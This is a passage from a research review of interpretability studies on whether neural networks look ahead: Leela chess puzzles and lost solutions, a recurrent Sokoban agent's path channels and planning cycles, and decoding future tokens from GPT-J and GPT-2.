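| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to g6 (correct) | 0.5% | 0.1% | 10.8% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 33.2% | 70.7% |
| Queen to g8, check | 40.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Rook to c4, attacking the queen | 0.3% | 69.4% | 14.9% | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
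| Queen to e6 | 4.5% | 0.2% | 13.1% | 13.5% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Pawn to h4 | 6.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 17.7% | 4.8% |

The first layers favour crude moves, such as a check with the queen and then an attack on the enemy queen. The sacrifice becomes the top choice only at layer 9, with a probability of 14.7%, which more than triples between layers 10 and 12.

The patching results for the same puzzle are consistent with this. Jenner and colleagues altered the board at h6, and that square has the largest effect in an early layer. The rook's destination, h4, becomes important in middle layers, and g6 becomes the most important square in late layers. So the sacrifice gains most of its probability at about the depth where information passes from h4 to g6, which is also the depth of L12H12. This shows only that the depths match, because the lens cannot identify which component caused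 the rise.

At layer 13, one layer before the end, the sacrifice loses 20 points and a quiet pawn move gains 16. The sacrifice is the correct move, and it recovers in the final layer, though in other puzzles the correct move does not.

### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz extended the search to the player's third and fourth moves in the line, which are the fifth and seventh when both sides' moves are counted. Averages over all puzzles hide large differences, so Cruz labels each puzzle by the squares the pieces land on, numbered in order of appearance. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because White lands on square 1 (g6), Black captures there, and White then lands on square 2 (h4). A puzzle in which all three moves end on different squares is a 123.

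L12H12 matters mainly in 112 puzzles. Patching it lowered the log-odds there by 0.73, a larger drop than for any other head in any type of three-move puzzle. In 122 and 123 puzzles, no single head mattered much. Among the 112 puzzles, L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, matters more in longer lines that don't.

For the fifth move, the size of the effect depends on the last three destinations in the line:

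| Last three destinations | What happens on the board | Effect of patching the fifth move's square | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves somewhere else | Strong | 11223 |
| A, B, C | All three moves go to different squares | Moderate | 11234 |
| A, C, C | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | Weak | 11233 |

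The same order holds for the third move, and roughly for the seventh. In 11223 puzzles, L12H12 carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third moves. Cruz concludes that the network applies a general mechanism at several points along a line, rather than a separate one for each distance. A few puzzle types do not fit the rule. In 12334 puzzles, for example, L12H12 draws on the third move's square, although under the rule it should draw on the fifth's.

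The mechanism works on moves 1, 2 and 3 and again on moves 3, 4 and 5, as one would expect if the network chains steps together. But the network could also have learned to spot "they take here, so I strike there" as a pattern on the board, without following the moves in order. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

There is much less evidence that Leela looks ahead as far as the seventh move, six moves beyond the present one. In puzzles where the relevant squares are distinct, patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe found that square only slightly more often in Leela than in a random network. Cruz thinks the seventh move is near the limit of the network's lookahead.

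The data may also be partly responsible. Even with looser filters, only about 2,200 seven-move puzzles were available. These filters let the weak network give the first move a probability of up to 20% and did not require the opponent's reply to be forced. The stated criteria check Leela's confidence in only the first three moves, so some puzzles may have a seventh move that Leela would not play even if it reached that position. In those puzzles, there is no reason to expect the move to appear in Leela's activations at the start.

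It is unclear how the network uses the opponent's moves, which are the second and fourth in the sequence. When one of these moves had a square not shared with another move, patching that square had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle. Probes nevertheless found these squares with high accuracy, though the fourth move was harder to predict than the fifth, which is the player's. Cruz suggests that the network uses information about the opponent's moves less directly. Patching may also miss its effect, because if Black has the same obvious reply on both boards, the activations for that reply will be much the same.

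### Two lines at once

To find out whether Leela considers more than one line of play, Cruz looked for puzzles in which the network gives each of two first moves, A and B, a probability of at least 30%. Leela also had to be at least 70% confident in how each line would continue, neither line could end in checkmate, and the important squares had to be distinct. Of about four million puzzles, 609 met these conditions. The four types with published results contain between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

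As expected, patching the square of B's first move made A more likely. Patching the square of B's *third* move often did so too, and the same held with A and B exchanged. The network therefore seems to represent both continuations at once, with each supporting its own first move. L12H12 carried information within each line but hardly any between them.

This falls short of search, because nothing here shows a mechanism that compares two evaluated lines and picks the better one. Leela's probabilities add up to one, so anything that weakens B strengthens A. Two separate calculations combined only in the softmax would give the same result.

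Cruz also wanted positions in which both lines were 112 puzzles that ended in mate. Lichess had none in which these lines began with Leela's top two moves, so Cruz built some by hand. In one simple example, Leela chose neither mate, but L12H12 still attended most, though only weakly, to the squares that mattered for those mates.

### Solutions lost before the output

Sandmann and colleagues found that this happens often. They used the lens to find *forgotten puzzles*, in which the correct move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the output. They applied much the same filters as before and also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the earlier ones had been played. The 2026 revision of their paper reports 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves, which is more than one forgotten puzzle for every three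 solved.

One of them is a rook sacrifice on g4. It is the network's top move from layer 4 to layer 13, where its probability stays at or above 61% and reaches 88% at layer 10. In the last layer its probability falls to 12%, and Leela's top move becomes a rook retreat with check on f1. When the researchers ran the value head on the position after each move, it estimated the chance of winning at 97.9% after the sacrifice and 0.8% after the retreat.

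This pattern is typical. In the forgotten set, 87.3% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaces the solution with a quiet move. Just under half end in checkmate. In 97.0% of the set, the value head gives a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the one the network chose. That last figure comes from running the network again on the later position, so it measures what Leela can recognise once it reaches that position, not what it had worked out beforehand.

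Early layers tend to rank checks and captures highly, and in this set 76.9% of the correct moves are checks and 77.9% are captures. An early layer might therefore rank the correct move first without the network having computed why it works, and a later layer might drop it for the same lack of analysis. The researchers give two answers to this objection. The first is that in 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move is still on top after the attention part of the very last layer, and only the final step, which processes each square separately, removes it.

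They also responded by repeating Jenner and colleagues' experiments, this time on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square again had an outsized effect in the middle layers. Removing the single weight in L12H12 reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6% of the puzzles, this weight mattered more than all the head's other weights combined. The probe found the third move's square in up to 79% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, which the researchers attributed to the low starting probability of the correct move.

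A narrower test gives a sense of how often lookahead puts the right move first. It used forgotten puzzles where patching had shown lookahead and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the one weight removed that move from first place in 29.9% of them, which is a lot for a single connection. This is direct evidence that some of the lost solutions came from lookahead, but it doesn't show that all 8,648 did.

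### Steering against safe play

Why would the network drop a winning move? The sacrifices suggested that late layers have a bias towards safety, and Sandmann and colleagues set out to measure it. They used formulas from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, which score a board for things like king safety and threats. For each such concept $c$ and each layer $\ell$, they computed how much the layer's preferred moves would change the score:

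$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr].$$

Here $s$ is the current board, $s_m$ is the board after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of $m$ read at layer $\ell$. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To see whether this shift causes the losses, the researchers pushed the activations the other way:

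$$h' = h + \alpha\, n\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

The vector $g$ is an average gradient, pointing in the direction that most increases the complete network's preference for the concept. Dividing $g$ by its length leaves only the direction. The factor $n$ is the average length of the activations at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength, with a negative value pushing against the concept. The researchers computed $g$ on positions from ordinary games, so it contained no information about the puzzles.

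Steering against the direction for opponent threats at layer 13, with $\alpha = -0.5$, gave the best result. In a test on a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, with the strength chosen on one half and tested on the other, steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Steering along random directions did much worse. On the separate set of 8,648 puzzles, the same intervention recovered 71.7% of the forgotten solutions.

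This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the losses, but on the general collection the intervention did more than restore forgotten solutions. It solved 519 more puzzles and lost 129. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, and it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten, and that nearly half of the 519 gains came from puzzles with no earlier solution to restore. The steering makes the network more aggressive, which helps on puzzles. The push is also large, at half the usual length of the activations.

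### A target that asked for the right move

Another possible explanation is that Leela may prefer the quiet moves because the search it was trained to imitate also preferred them. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running that search on each forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and the correct move got the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. Measured by the training loss, the second-to-last layer was closer to the training target than the final output was in 77.5% of the puzzles.

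So if these positions had come up in training, the loss would have pushed the network towards the solution, but they most likely never did. The researchers think the network learned to play cautiously, which works well in ordinary games, and that it also does so in rare positions where caution is wrong. Four other Leela networks of different sizes also find solutions in earlier layers and lose them before the output, though the researchers tested the causes in only one network.

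The final layer improves the network's play overall. In the tournament between layers, the complete network rated about 600 points higher than layer 13. The final layer makes the network miss some brilliant sacrifices, but it presumably also prevents many more unsound ones.

Search can repair the damage. At every step, it follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(m) + c\,P(m)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_j N(j)}}{1+N(m)},$$

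where $Q(m)$ is the average result found below the move so far, $P(m)$ is the policy head's probability, $N(m)$ counts visits and $c$ is a number that grows slowly during the search. A low $P(m)$ delays the first visits to a sacrifice, but once the search has seen where it leads, $Q(m)$ takes over. With enough search the engine recovers forgotten puzzles. It needs more of it with the final layer's probabilities than with those of the layer before, and on puzzles the network already solves, the final layer helps.

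### From a represented future to a move

The forgotten puzzles show that the network can find a mate, carry that information to the first move's square, and still not play the mate. In one of them, a mate in two, the correct move gets a probability of 5.8%. Cutting the single weight in L12H12 lowers it to 1.0%, a drop of 1.79 in log-odds, so the lookahead is active and makes the correct move more likely. The move would have needed a further 2.8 in log-odds to reach even odds, and other parts of the network were making it less likely.

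This still counts as lookahead, but the tests measure only its contribution to the choice of move, not whether that contribution is large enough to decide the choice. That question could not arise in the studies of solved puzzles, because the network had chosen the right move in all of them.

Probes and patching can overstate how much of a network's behaviour its lookahead controls, but behaviour can also understate how far ahead the network looks. Someone who watched only Leela's moves would see it miss a simple mate and conclude that it cannot look two moves ahead. In many of these positions that would be wrong, and a change elsewhere, such as giving less weight to the opponent's threats, could lead Leela to play the mate. Sandmann and colleagues connect this with a worry about hidden capabilities, which a model has but does not show in its output until conditions change.

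### What the choice of puzzles leaves out

All of this evidence comes from positions that researchers selected because Leela was likely to look ahead in them. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They kept only one puzzle in forty, and the puzzles were already unusual moments from real games, so their results show that the network can look ahead but very little about how often it does.

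In the 17% of selected puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, the effects are generally much weaker, and the special weight in L12H12 matters less than the rest of the head combined. The averages would have been lower if the filter had not favoured sacrifices so heavily, so a figure like 1.88 should not be generalized to chess as a whole.

Jenner and colleagues and, for the most part, Cruz also kept only puzzles that Leela gets right. This was reasonable, because a network that misses the solution may be following another line that nobody has written down. But it means that they measured lookahead where it had probably succeeded. The forgotten puzzles only partly relax this condition, because the correct move still had to rank first at some layer, and Leela still had to find the rest of the line when shown the later boards. For patching, Sandmann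 and colleagues also had to leave out puzzles where the relevant squares overlapped or no suitable altered board existed, which left 5,597 of the 8,648.

The three studies are also not fully independent. They use the same network, apart from the extra training to ignore history, and the same source of puzzles. The later two reused the first study's code and filtering method. Their agreement makes a simple mistake less likely, but a bias in the method would affect them all.

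Testing ordinary positions would be the natural remedy, but it is difficult because all the main experiments require the third move's destination square to be known in advance. That square is known in a puzzle with one forced line. In a quiet middlegame with five reasonable moves and as many replies to each, there is no single third move to patch or to train a probe on. Failing to find one would therefore not show that the network had stopped looking ahead.

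## Sokoban: plans that grow while the network runs

In chess, researchers could only look for a future move where the opponent's reply was more or less forced. Sokoban has no opponent or randomness, so researchers can let a network play a level to the end and then label every earlier moment with what the network did later. The DRC, a recurrent network that several groups have studied on Sokoban, also keeps its activations from one step to the next, so researchers can watch a plan develop.

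### A game of irreversible pushes

A standard level is a 10 by 10 grid with walls around the edge, leaving an 8 by 8 playing area. It contains four boxes and four targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. To push a box away from a wall, the agent would have to stand inside the wall. A box against a straight wall can therefore only slide along it, and a box in a corner can't be moved.

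The rewards make short-sighted moves attractive. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues used, the agent gains 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for removing it, loses 0.1 for every step, and gains 10 for solving the level. Putting the nearest box on the nearest target earns a point immediately, but that box may then block the only path for another. The agent may not discover this until 30 steps later, when it's too late to fix.

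### The first claim that the network plans

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the DRC in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. Earlier designs had often built the structure of a planning algorithm into the network. Guez and colleagues wanted to know whether a network made of standard parts would learn to plan by itself.

The best version has three layers, and the network runs through all three of them three times before each action. Each layer holds 32 channels, and a channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. To update a square, the layer combines the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using a small table of weights called a kernel. It uses the same kernels everywhere on the board. If $i_t$ is the encoded board at step $t$ and $f$ is one round through the three layers, the network's new state is

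$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1},\, i_t),\, i_t),\, i_t).$$

The old state $s_{t-1}$ is what remains from the previous step, so the DRC, unlike Leela, can continue with a plan it already has.

Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach. They asked whether a network that had learned to copy a planning algorithm almost perfectly should be denied the label of planner just because of its internal workings. They thought a planner should handle new layouts, learn from little data and do better with more computing time, and the DRC did all three. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of unseen levels from the easiest of three sets. I2A, which has forward simulation built in, solved 84% when they retrained it.

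A ResNet, an ordinary network with no memory, solved 96% of the same levels. Success rates alone therefore couldn't show whether the network with memory was planning, so Bush and colleagues examined its internals.

### Reading a route square by square

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network with one set of numbers per square would also plan square by square. They gave each square two labels. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label is "never" if the event won't happen. For example, if the next push off a square will be to the right, twelve steps from now, the square's second label is "right" until that push happens.

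Their smallest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer holds at the square being predicted. At all three layers, these probes did far better than a baseline probe of the same kind trained on the raw board. Letting a probe also see the eight neighbouring squares helped the baseline a lot, as one would expect, since nearby walls and corridors affect where a box can go. It hardly helped the probes on the network, which suggests that the network stores its prediction for a square at that square.

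When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though an arrow was sometimes missing. They then made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation on an unchanged board. The probes' F1 scores rose over these rounds, so the represented plan came closer to what the agent would later do.

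In individual levels, the arrows spread forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, with several routes growing at once. Sometimes a short route appeared, ran into an obstacle and was replaced by a longer one. Bush and colleagues compared this with bidirectional search, a classical method that works from both the start and the goal towards the middle.

### Forcing the longer route

To test whether the agent follows these arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent took it. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test the agent's own route and 200 to test the route of a box. As a control, they used vectors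 of similar length from probes with random weights.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 98.8% is the most impressive figure, but its control is noisy. The random probes averaged 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five attempts. Since a success rate can't be below zero, a spread that wide means at least one random probe worked in about 70% of the levels. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The box result at layer 3 is lower but more convincing, because random probes almost never had the same effect.

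These were simple levels built for the test. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated it on 24,000 cases from the hard set, using the more exact editing rule described earlier. Their probe for box directions had an F1 of 86.4%. Editing the activations at a box's current square made the agent push the box in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time.

The researchers noticed that many failures involved pushes that would have got the box stuck, such as a push against a wall that the box would later have to leave. So they also calculated a best case, trying all three alternative directions and counting a success if any of them worked. This raised the figure to 82.5%. But three independent tries with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time, so we would expect a figure about this high even if the failures had nothing to do with stuck boxes. The 49.3% average is safer to quote, and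 it is still about seven times the figure for the agent's own directions.

When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually dropped the inferior plan and found a better one. The DRC keeps working on its plan while it plays, rather than writing it once and then carrying it out.

### Fifty steps ahead

The box-direction probe correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 environment steps before they happened. This is by far the largest lookahead figure for a game-playing network so far in this report, but it needs careful interpretation because the agent spends many of those steps walking between boxes, and Sokoban has no opponent to make the future uncertain.

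The median solution in the easiest training set takes 30 steps, so even on harder levels a horizon of 50 steps often reaches the end. The 50-step figure may therefore reflect the length of the levels more than any limit of the network. It also excludes the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming, because Taufeeque and colleagues left those steps out when they trained and tested their probes.

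The 50-step figure and the causal figures also come from different tests. The edits targeted the square where a box was standing, which mostly affects what happens to that box next. They show that the agent uses the representation, but not that a decoded move 50 steps away affects its current action.

A network doesn't need memory to forecast this far ahead. The same kind of probe predicted the ResNet's box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy, and the probe's score improved through the early and middle layers. The ResNet seems to work out its plan anew at every step. A smaller DRC with one layer and one round per step also represents box moves, but the probe was noticeably worse at predicting that network's distant moves.

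### Time to think, and how the agent gets it

Taufeeque and colleagues also studied the effect of giving the network extra time, by showing it the first board repeatedly and ignoring its chosen actions. Six of these thinking steps raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 4.7 percentage points. The benefit fell slightly beyond 16 steps.

In levels that the network solved only with extra thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early without them. In one such level, three boxes matter: A, B and C. Without extra steps, the agent starts by pushing C one square to the right. When it later tries to bring A to its target, it blocks B and can no longer solve the level. With six thinking steps, it moves A first and has room for the others. The extra steps therefore help at least partly by keeping the network from making a hasty push before it has found a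 better one.

The agent also sometimes gives itself extra time by walking in a small circle and returning to where it started without touching a box. Each step carries a 0.1-point penalty, so a two-step detour loses 0.2 points. Leaving the other rewards aside, the detour is worthwhile if it raises the chance of earning the final 10 points by more than 2 percentage points.

The researchers found 13,702 of these cycles on the medium levels, and most began within the first five steps. On hard levels, the represented plan was worse when a cycle began, with an F1 of 51% compared with 68% at matching moments elsewhere. It then improved faster, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced cycles with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path afterward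 for 30 steps or more in at least 60% of levels.

They also trained new networks that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These networks stood still more often as the penalty fell, while the total time spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly constant. Together, these results are good evidence that training rewarded the cycles because they give the network more time to compute. Some cycles are probably accidents. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle did poorly, so the network may have no explicit representation of being in one.

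### Channels that hold a path

Probes can show that a plan exists without explaining how the network makes it. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025, revised 2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined all 96 channels of the DRC by hand and then studied the weights that connect them. They found that 59 channels hold parts of paths. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means the agent will push a box to the right from there.

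The current board alone explained these channels' activity poorly. In a simple regression, features such as walls, boxes and targets gave correlations below 20% for every channel. Adding the agent's future moves raised the correlation to 66.4% for the box channels.

A single number per direction would not be enough when two boxes cross the same square at different times. If one box will go right from that square and another will later go down, the network has to store both moves. It does this with short-term and long-term channels. The short-term channels predict the next ten or so steps very well. The long-term channels store the later push, and once the first box has gone, the activation for that push moves into the short-term channel for "down".

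To test whether these channels store the plan, the researchers erased the information carried over from earlier steps and kept only what the network could compute from the latest board. Erasing it from the path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing it from the other 37 channels reduced the rate by 10.5%, while erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. Four more networks trained from different random starting points developed similar channels and similar connections between them.

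The network's first layers mark a few squares at the agent, the boxes and the targets, and paths begin there. Other kernels then extend each path one square at a time in its current direction, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. A weaker set of kernels lets a path turn a corner. Walls and targets contribute negative numbers that stop the path from going further. These can also travel back along the path and weaken it, which is how the network abandons a route that leads nowhere.

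The researchers tested this last step by finding moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The lower figure counts less against this step because short-term channels also use negative values for other purposes, such as choosing between directions.

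### A small grid by hand

A simplified version makes the process easier to follow. The rules and numbers here are invented, but they copy the main parts of the circuit. Take this corner of a level, with open floor above it and to its left so that the agent can get behind the box:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | box | floor | floor |
| **2** | floor | wall | floor |
| **3** | wall | wall | target |

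The agent can push the box on a1 right or down. Pushing it down would be an irreversible mistake, because the walls below and to the right of a2 would trap it there.

Each number below gives the strength of the plan to push a box in one direction from one square. At the start, "down" is slightly stronger than "right" on a1. The target adds 1.0 to "down" on c2, the square above it. In each round, a path grows by one square, and the new number is 80% of the one it came from. A push into a wall gets −1.0, and the next round adds 80% of that number to the square before it.

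| Push | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 down | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| a1 right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| a2 down | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| b1 right | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| c1 right | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| c1 down | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| c2 down | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In round 1, the path from the box reaches b1, and the path from the target reaches back to c1. The downward path has hit the wall below a2, but this hasn't affected a1 yet. If the agent acted now, it would push the box down and lose the level. In round 2, the negative number reaches a1 and reduces "down" there to $1.0 - 0.8 = 0.2$.

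The network then has to select one direction per square. In the real DRC, short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so the strongest one survives. Here "right" is strongest on a1 and "down" is strongest on c1, which gives the correct route of right, right, down, down. If the agent starts to the left of the box, this takes six environment steps, four to push the box and two to walk around it before pushing it down. With one fewer round of computation, the agent would have ruined the level.

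### Where a path fades

The kernels work on a board of any size, but the last part of the DRC, which turns the path channels into an action, only accepts the original 10 by 10 grid. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a much simpler readout and tried the network on larger boards. It solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. On specially built zig-zag levels, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however much computing time it had.

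A 40 by 40 level showed what goes wrong. Taufeeque and colleagues found that path activations faded after 10 to 15 squares, so the part growing from the box and the part growing from the target never met. In the small grid above, each new square keeps 80% of the previous value, and after $n$ squares a starting value of 1 has become

$$v_n = 0.8^n,$$

which is about 0.11 after 10 squares and 0.035 after 15. More rounds don't help if there is almost nothing left to pass on.

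The researchers fixed this without retraining the network by multiplying the kernels that pass activations on by a constant. The activations then travelled further and the network solved the level. The researchers give the constant as 1.4 in the main text of their paper, but in an appendix they attribute the success to 1.2 and show the network stuck in a loop at 1.4. The invented numbers can illustrate why the choice might matter. Multiplying 0.8 by 1.2 gives 0.96, which leaves 54% of the original value after 15 squares. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 1.12, so the values would grow at every square until something capped them. With 1.2, the network also solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25.

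On an ordinary board, the 50 steps of lookahead usually cover several boxes and the agent's walks between them. Each box needs only a fairly short route, and the long-term channels can store the later routes until the agent needs them. A network can therefore look 50 steps ahead on boards like those it was trained on and still fail to find a route from a single box to a target 30 squares away.

### Is it search?

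Bush and colleagues inferred that the network evaluates its plans because it replaced bad routes and switched boxes to different targets. But this evidence comes from examples in which they interpreted the changing arrows, and a heuristic that gradually corrects its errors could produce similar pictures.

If the network compares plans, it should hold a value for each one, so Taufeeque and colleagues looked for these values. The DRC has an output that estimates future reward, and a probe on the whole board could predict this estimate almost perfectly. But the researchers suspected that the probe was just counting the squares the agent was going to step on, since every step reduces the reward by the same amount. Probes on single squares did worse, and the researchers saw no sign that these probes were reading the values of different plans.

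They also compared the network with A\*, a standard search algorithm. The network did not generally need more thinking steps on levels where A\* has to examine more positions. This is evidence against the network searching the way A\* does, but the researchers accepted that the network might search with different heuristics.

In later work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues, much the same group, argue that the value was in the paths all along. A path's strength rises or falls with what the network finds further along it, and the network follows the strongest one. When the researchers cut the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good routes both stayed active. So the network does represent alternatives at the same time, and the researchers have located the mechanism that picks one.

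This could also explain the earlier failure. The probes were trained to find the expected reward, which depends heavily on how many steps remain, but path strength doesn't measure length. In one test, the researchers gave the network two partly finished paths, both two squares short of the target, and the network chose the longer path because that path's activation was stronger when it reached the target. In normal play, the network favors short routes mostly because they connect first.

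Whether this counts as search depends on whether the network has to evaluate only routes for single boxes or plans for the whole level. For a single box, it generates several routes, weakens those that run into walls and selects one of the rest. That seems close enough to call search, even though the network ranks routes by something other than length. The case is much weaker for a whole level, because the network handles each box separately and nobody has found evidence that it evaluates complete solutions or compares them. In one level, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target, which comparing complete plans should prevent.

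The researchers may not have found everything the network does, since it has already turned out to be more like a search algorithm than it first appeared. They could not label 21 of the channels, some of which seem to matter on difficult levels, and they can't yet explain what determines when the network leaves one box to work on another.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the DRC a mesa-optimiser, with path strength as its learned value function. They point out that path strength doesn't depend on a path's length, whereas the training reward penalises every step. They consider this difference benign, and in Sokoban it is, because the agent still solves the level and at worst takes a longer route.

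## How many tokens ahead can be read from a language model

In Sokoban, probes could read box moves 50 steps ahead, partly because a board leaves few sensible routes. Ordinary text can continue in many more ways. Researchers have tried to decode different things from language models, including the next few tokens, the subject of the next paragraph and the length of a whole answer. The distance they report depends heavily on which they chose.

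### Four tokens from one vector

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the coming text they could recover from a single activation vector in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The vector at "in" has to produce "New", and they tested whether such a vector also contains later tokens, like "York".

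The researchers first trained linear models to predict each later token from the vector. They also tried transplanting the vector into an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", to see whether GPT-J would write about New York. Handwritten prompts worked poorly, so they trained a prompt of ten adjustable input vectors to bring out as much of the original continuation as possible.

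The trained prompt recovered the second upcoming token in just over 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only the frequencies of word pairs. The last layer gave the best results for the next token, and the middle layers for later ones. Accuracy rose with the model's confidence, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. Names made up of several tokens were no easier to recover than other text, so the result doesn't come only from memorised phrases like "New York". The tests stopped at the fourth upcoming token.

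The 48% is probably somewhat too high. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token, which favours predictable passages. In the transplant tests they also supplied the tokens in between, so the model had already been given "New" when it had to produce "York". The linear models were not given these tokens. When the last token before the prediction was a lowercase word or the start of one, the better linear model was right 26.4% of the time and the trained prompt 51.9%. Some of that difference may come from the supplied token.

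### Preparation or a by-product

If "York" is in the vector, it may be there only because the model needed to represent New York as a whole to write "New". In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call this the *breadcrumbs* explanation, in which computation for the present token happens to help with later ones. The alternative is *pre-caching*, in which the model computes something now that is useful only later.

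To separate the two, they changed how a model is trained. In ordinary training, the model predicts the next token at every position, and each position $j$ has a loss $\ell_j$ that measures how bad its prediction was. Later positions can attend to earlier ones, so $\ell_j$ also depends on what the network computed earlier. Training follows that dependence backwards and adjusts the earlier computation too. All positions share the same parameters, but suppose for the moment that each position $i$ had its own copy, $\theta_i$. The total adjustment would then follow

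$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve a position's own prediction. Those with $j > i$ improve later predictions, which encourages pre-caching. Wu and colleagues' *myopic training* drops the $j > i$ terms. A later position can still read earlier activations, but training treats those activations as fixed, so it never rewards the network for preparing them. "Myopic" describes the training signal, not the model's goals. If the myopic model has a higher loss than an ordinary one, the difference measures how much pre-caching helped the ordinary model.

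They first checked the method on an artificial task that needs preparation. At each position the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch. Depending on the switch, it must output either $x_n$ itself or

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}).$$

Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network. It is much easier to compute $\sin(10\,x_n)$ at position $n$, where the value has no use, and let later positions add up the results. A two-layer transformer trained in the ordinary way did this, and probes found the sine after its first layer. Its loss, scaled by how often the sum was needed, was between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic version's scaled loss was between 0.97 and 1.26, and a model that always outputs zero gets 1.26.

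On real text the difference was far smaller. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 4.6 million sequences of up to 64 tokens:

| Version of GPT-2 | What it can use from earlier positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Activations trained to help later tokens too | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Activations trained only for their own next token | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | Activations copied from the ordinary model, which stays fixed | 3.26 |
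| Bigram | Nothing | 5.33 |

The gap of 0.12 between the first two means that the myopic model gives the correct token about 11% less probability on a typical prediction. Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model keeps 94% of that benefit. The ordinary model's loss is only 0.02 higher than the locally myopic model's, which indicates how little accuracy on the current token it loses by also computing for later ones. Breadcrumbs therefore seem to explain most of what GPT-2 passes forward.

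Pre-caching matters more in larger models. Wu and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million upwards. They only trained existing models further, again on 64-token sequences, so we can learn little from the results about preparation over longer texts.

However, a small gap doesn't rule out lookahead. If a model represents "accountant" and therefore writes "an", that representation helps with the present token, so myopic training could also teach it, and Wu and colleagues would count it as a breadcrumb. By contrast, the sine only prepares for later output and doesn't affect the present output, so it isn't lookahead in the sense used here.

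### Reading the whole answer from the prompt

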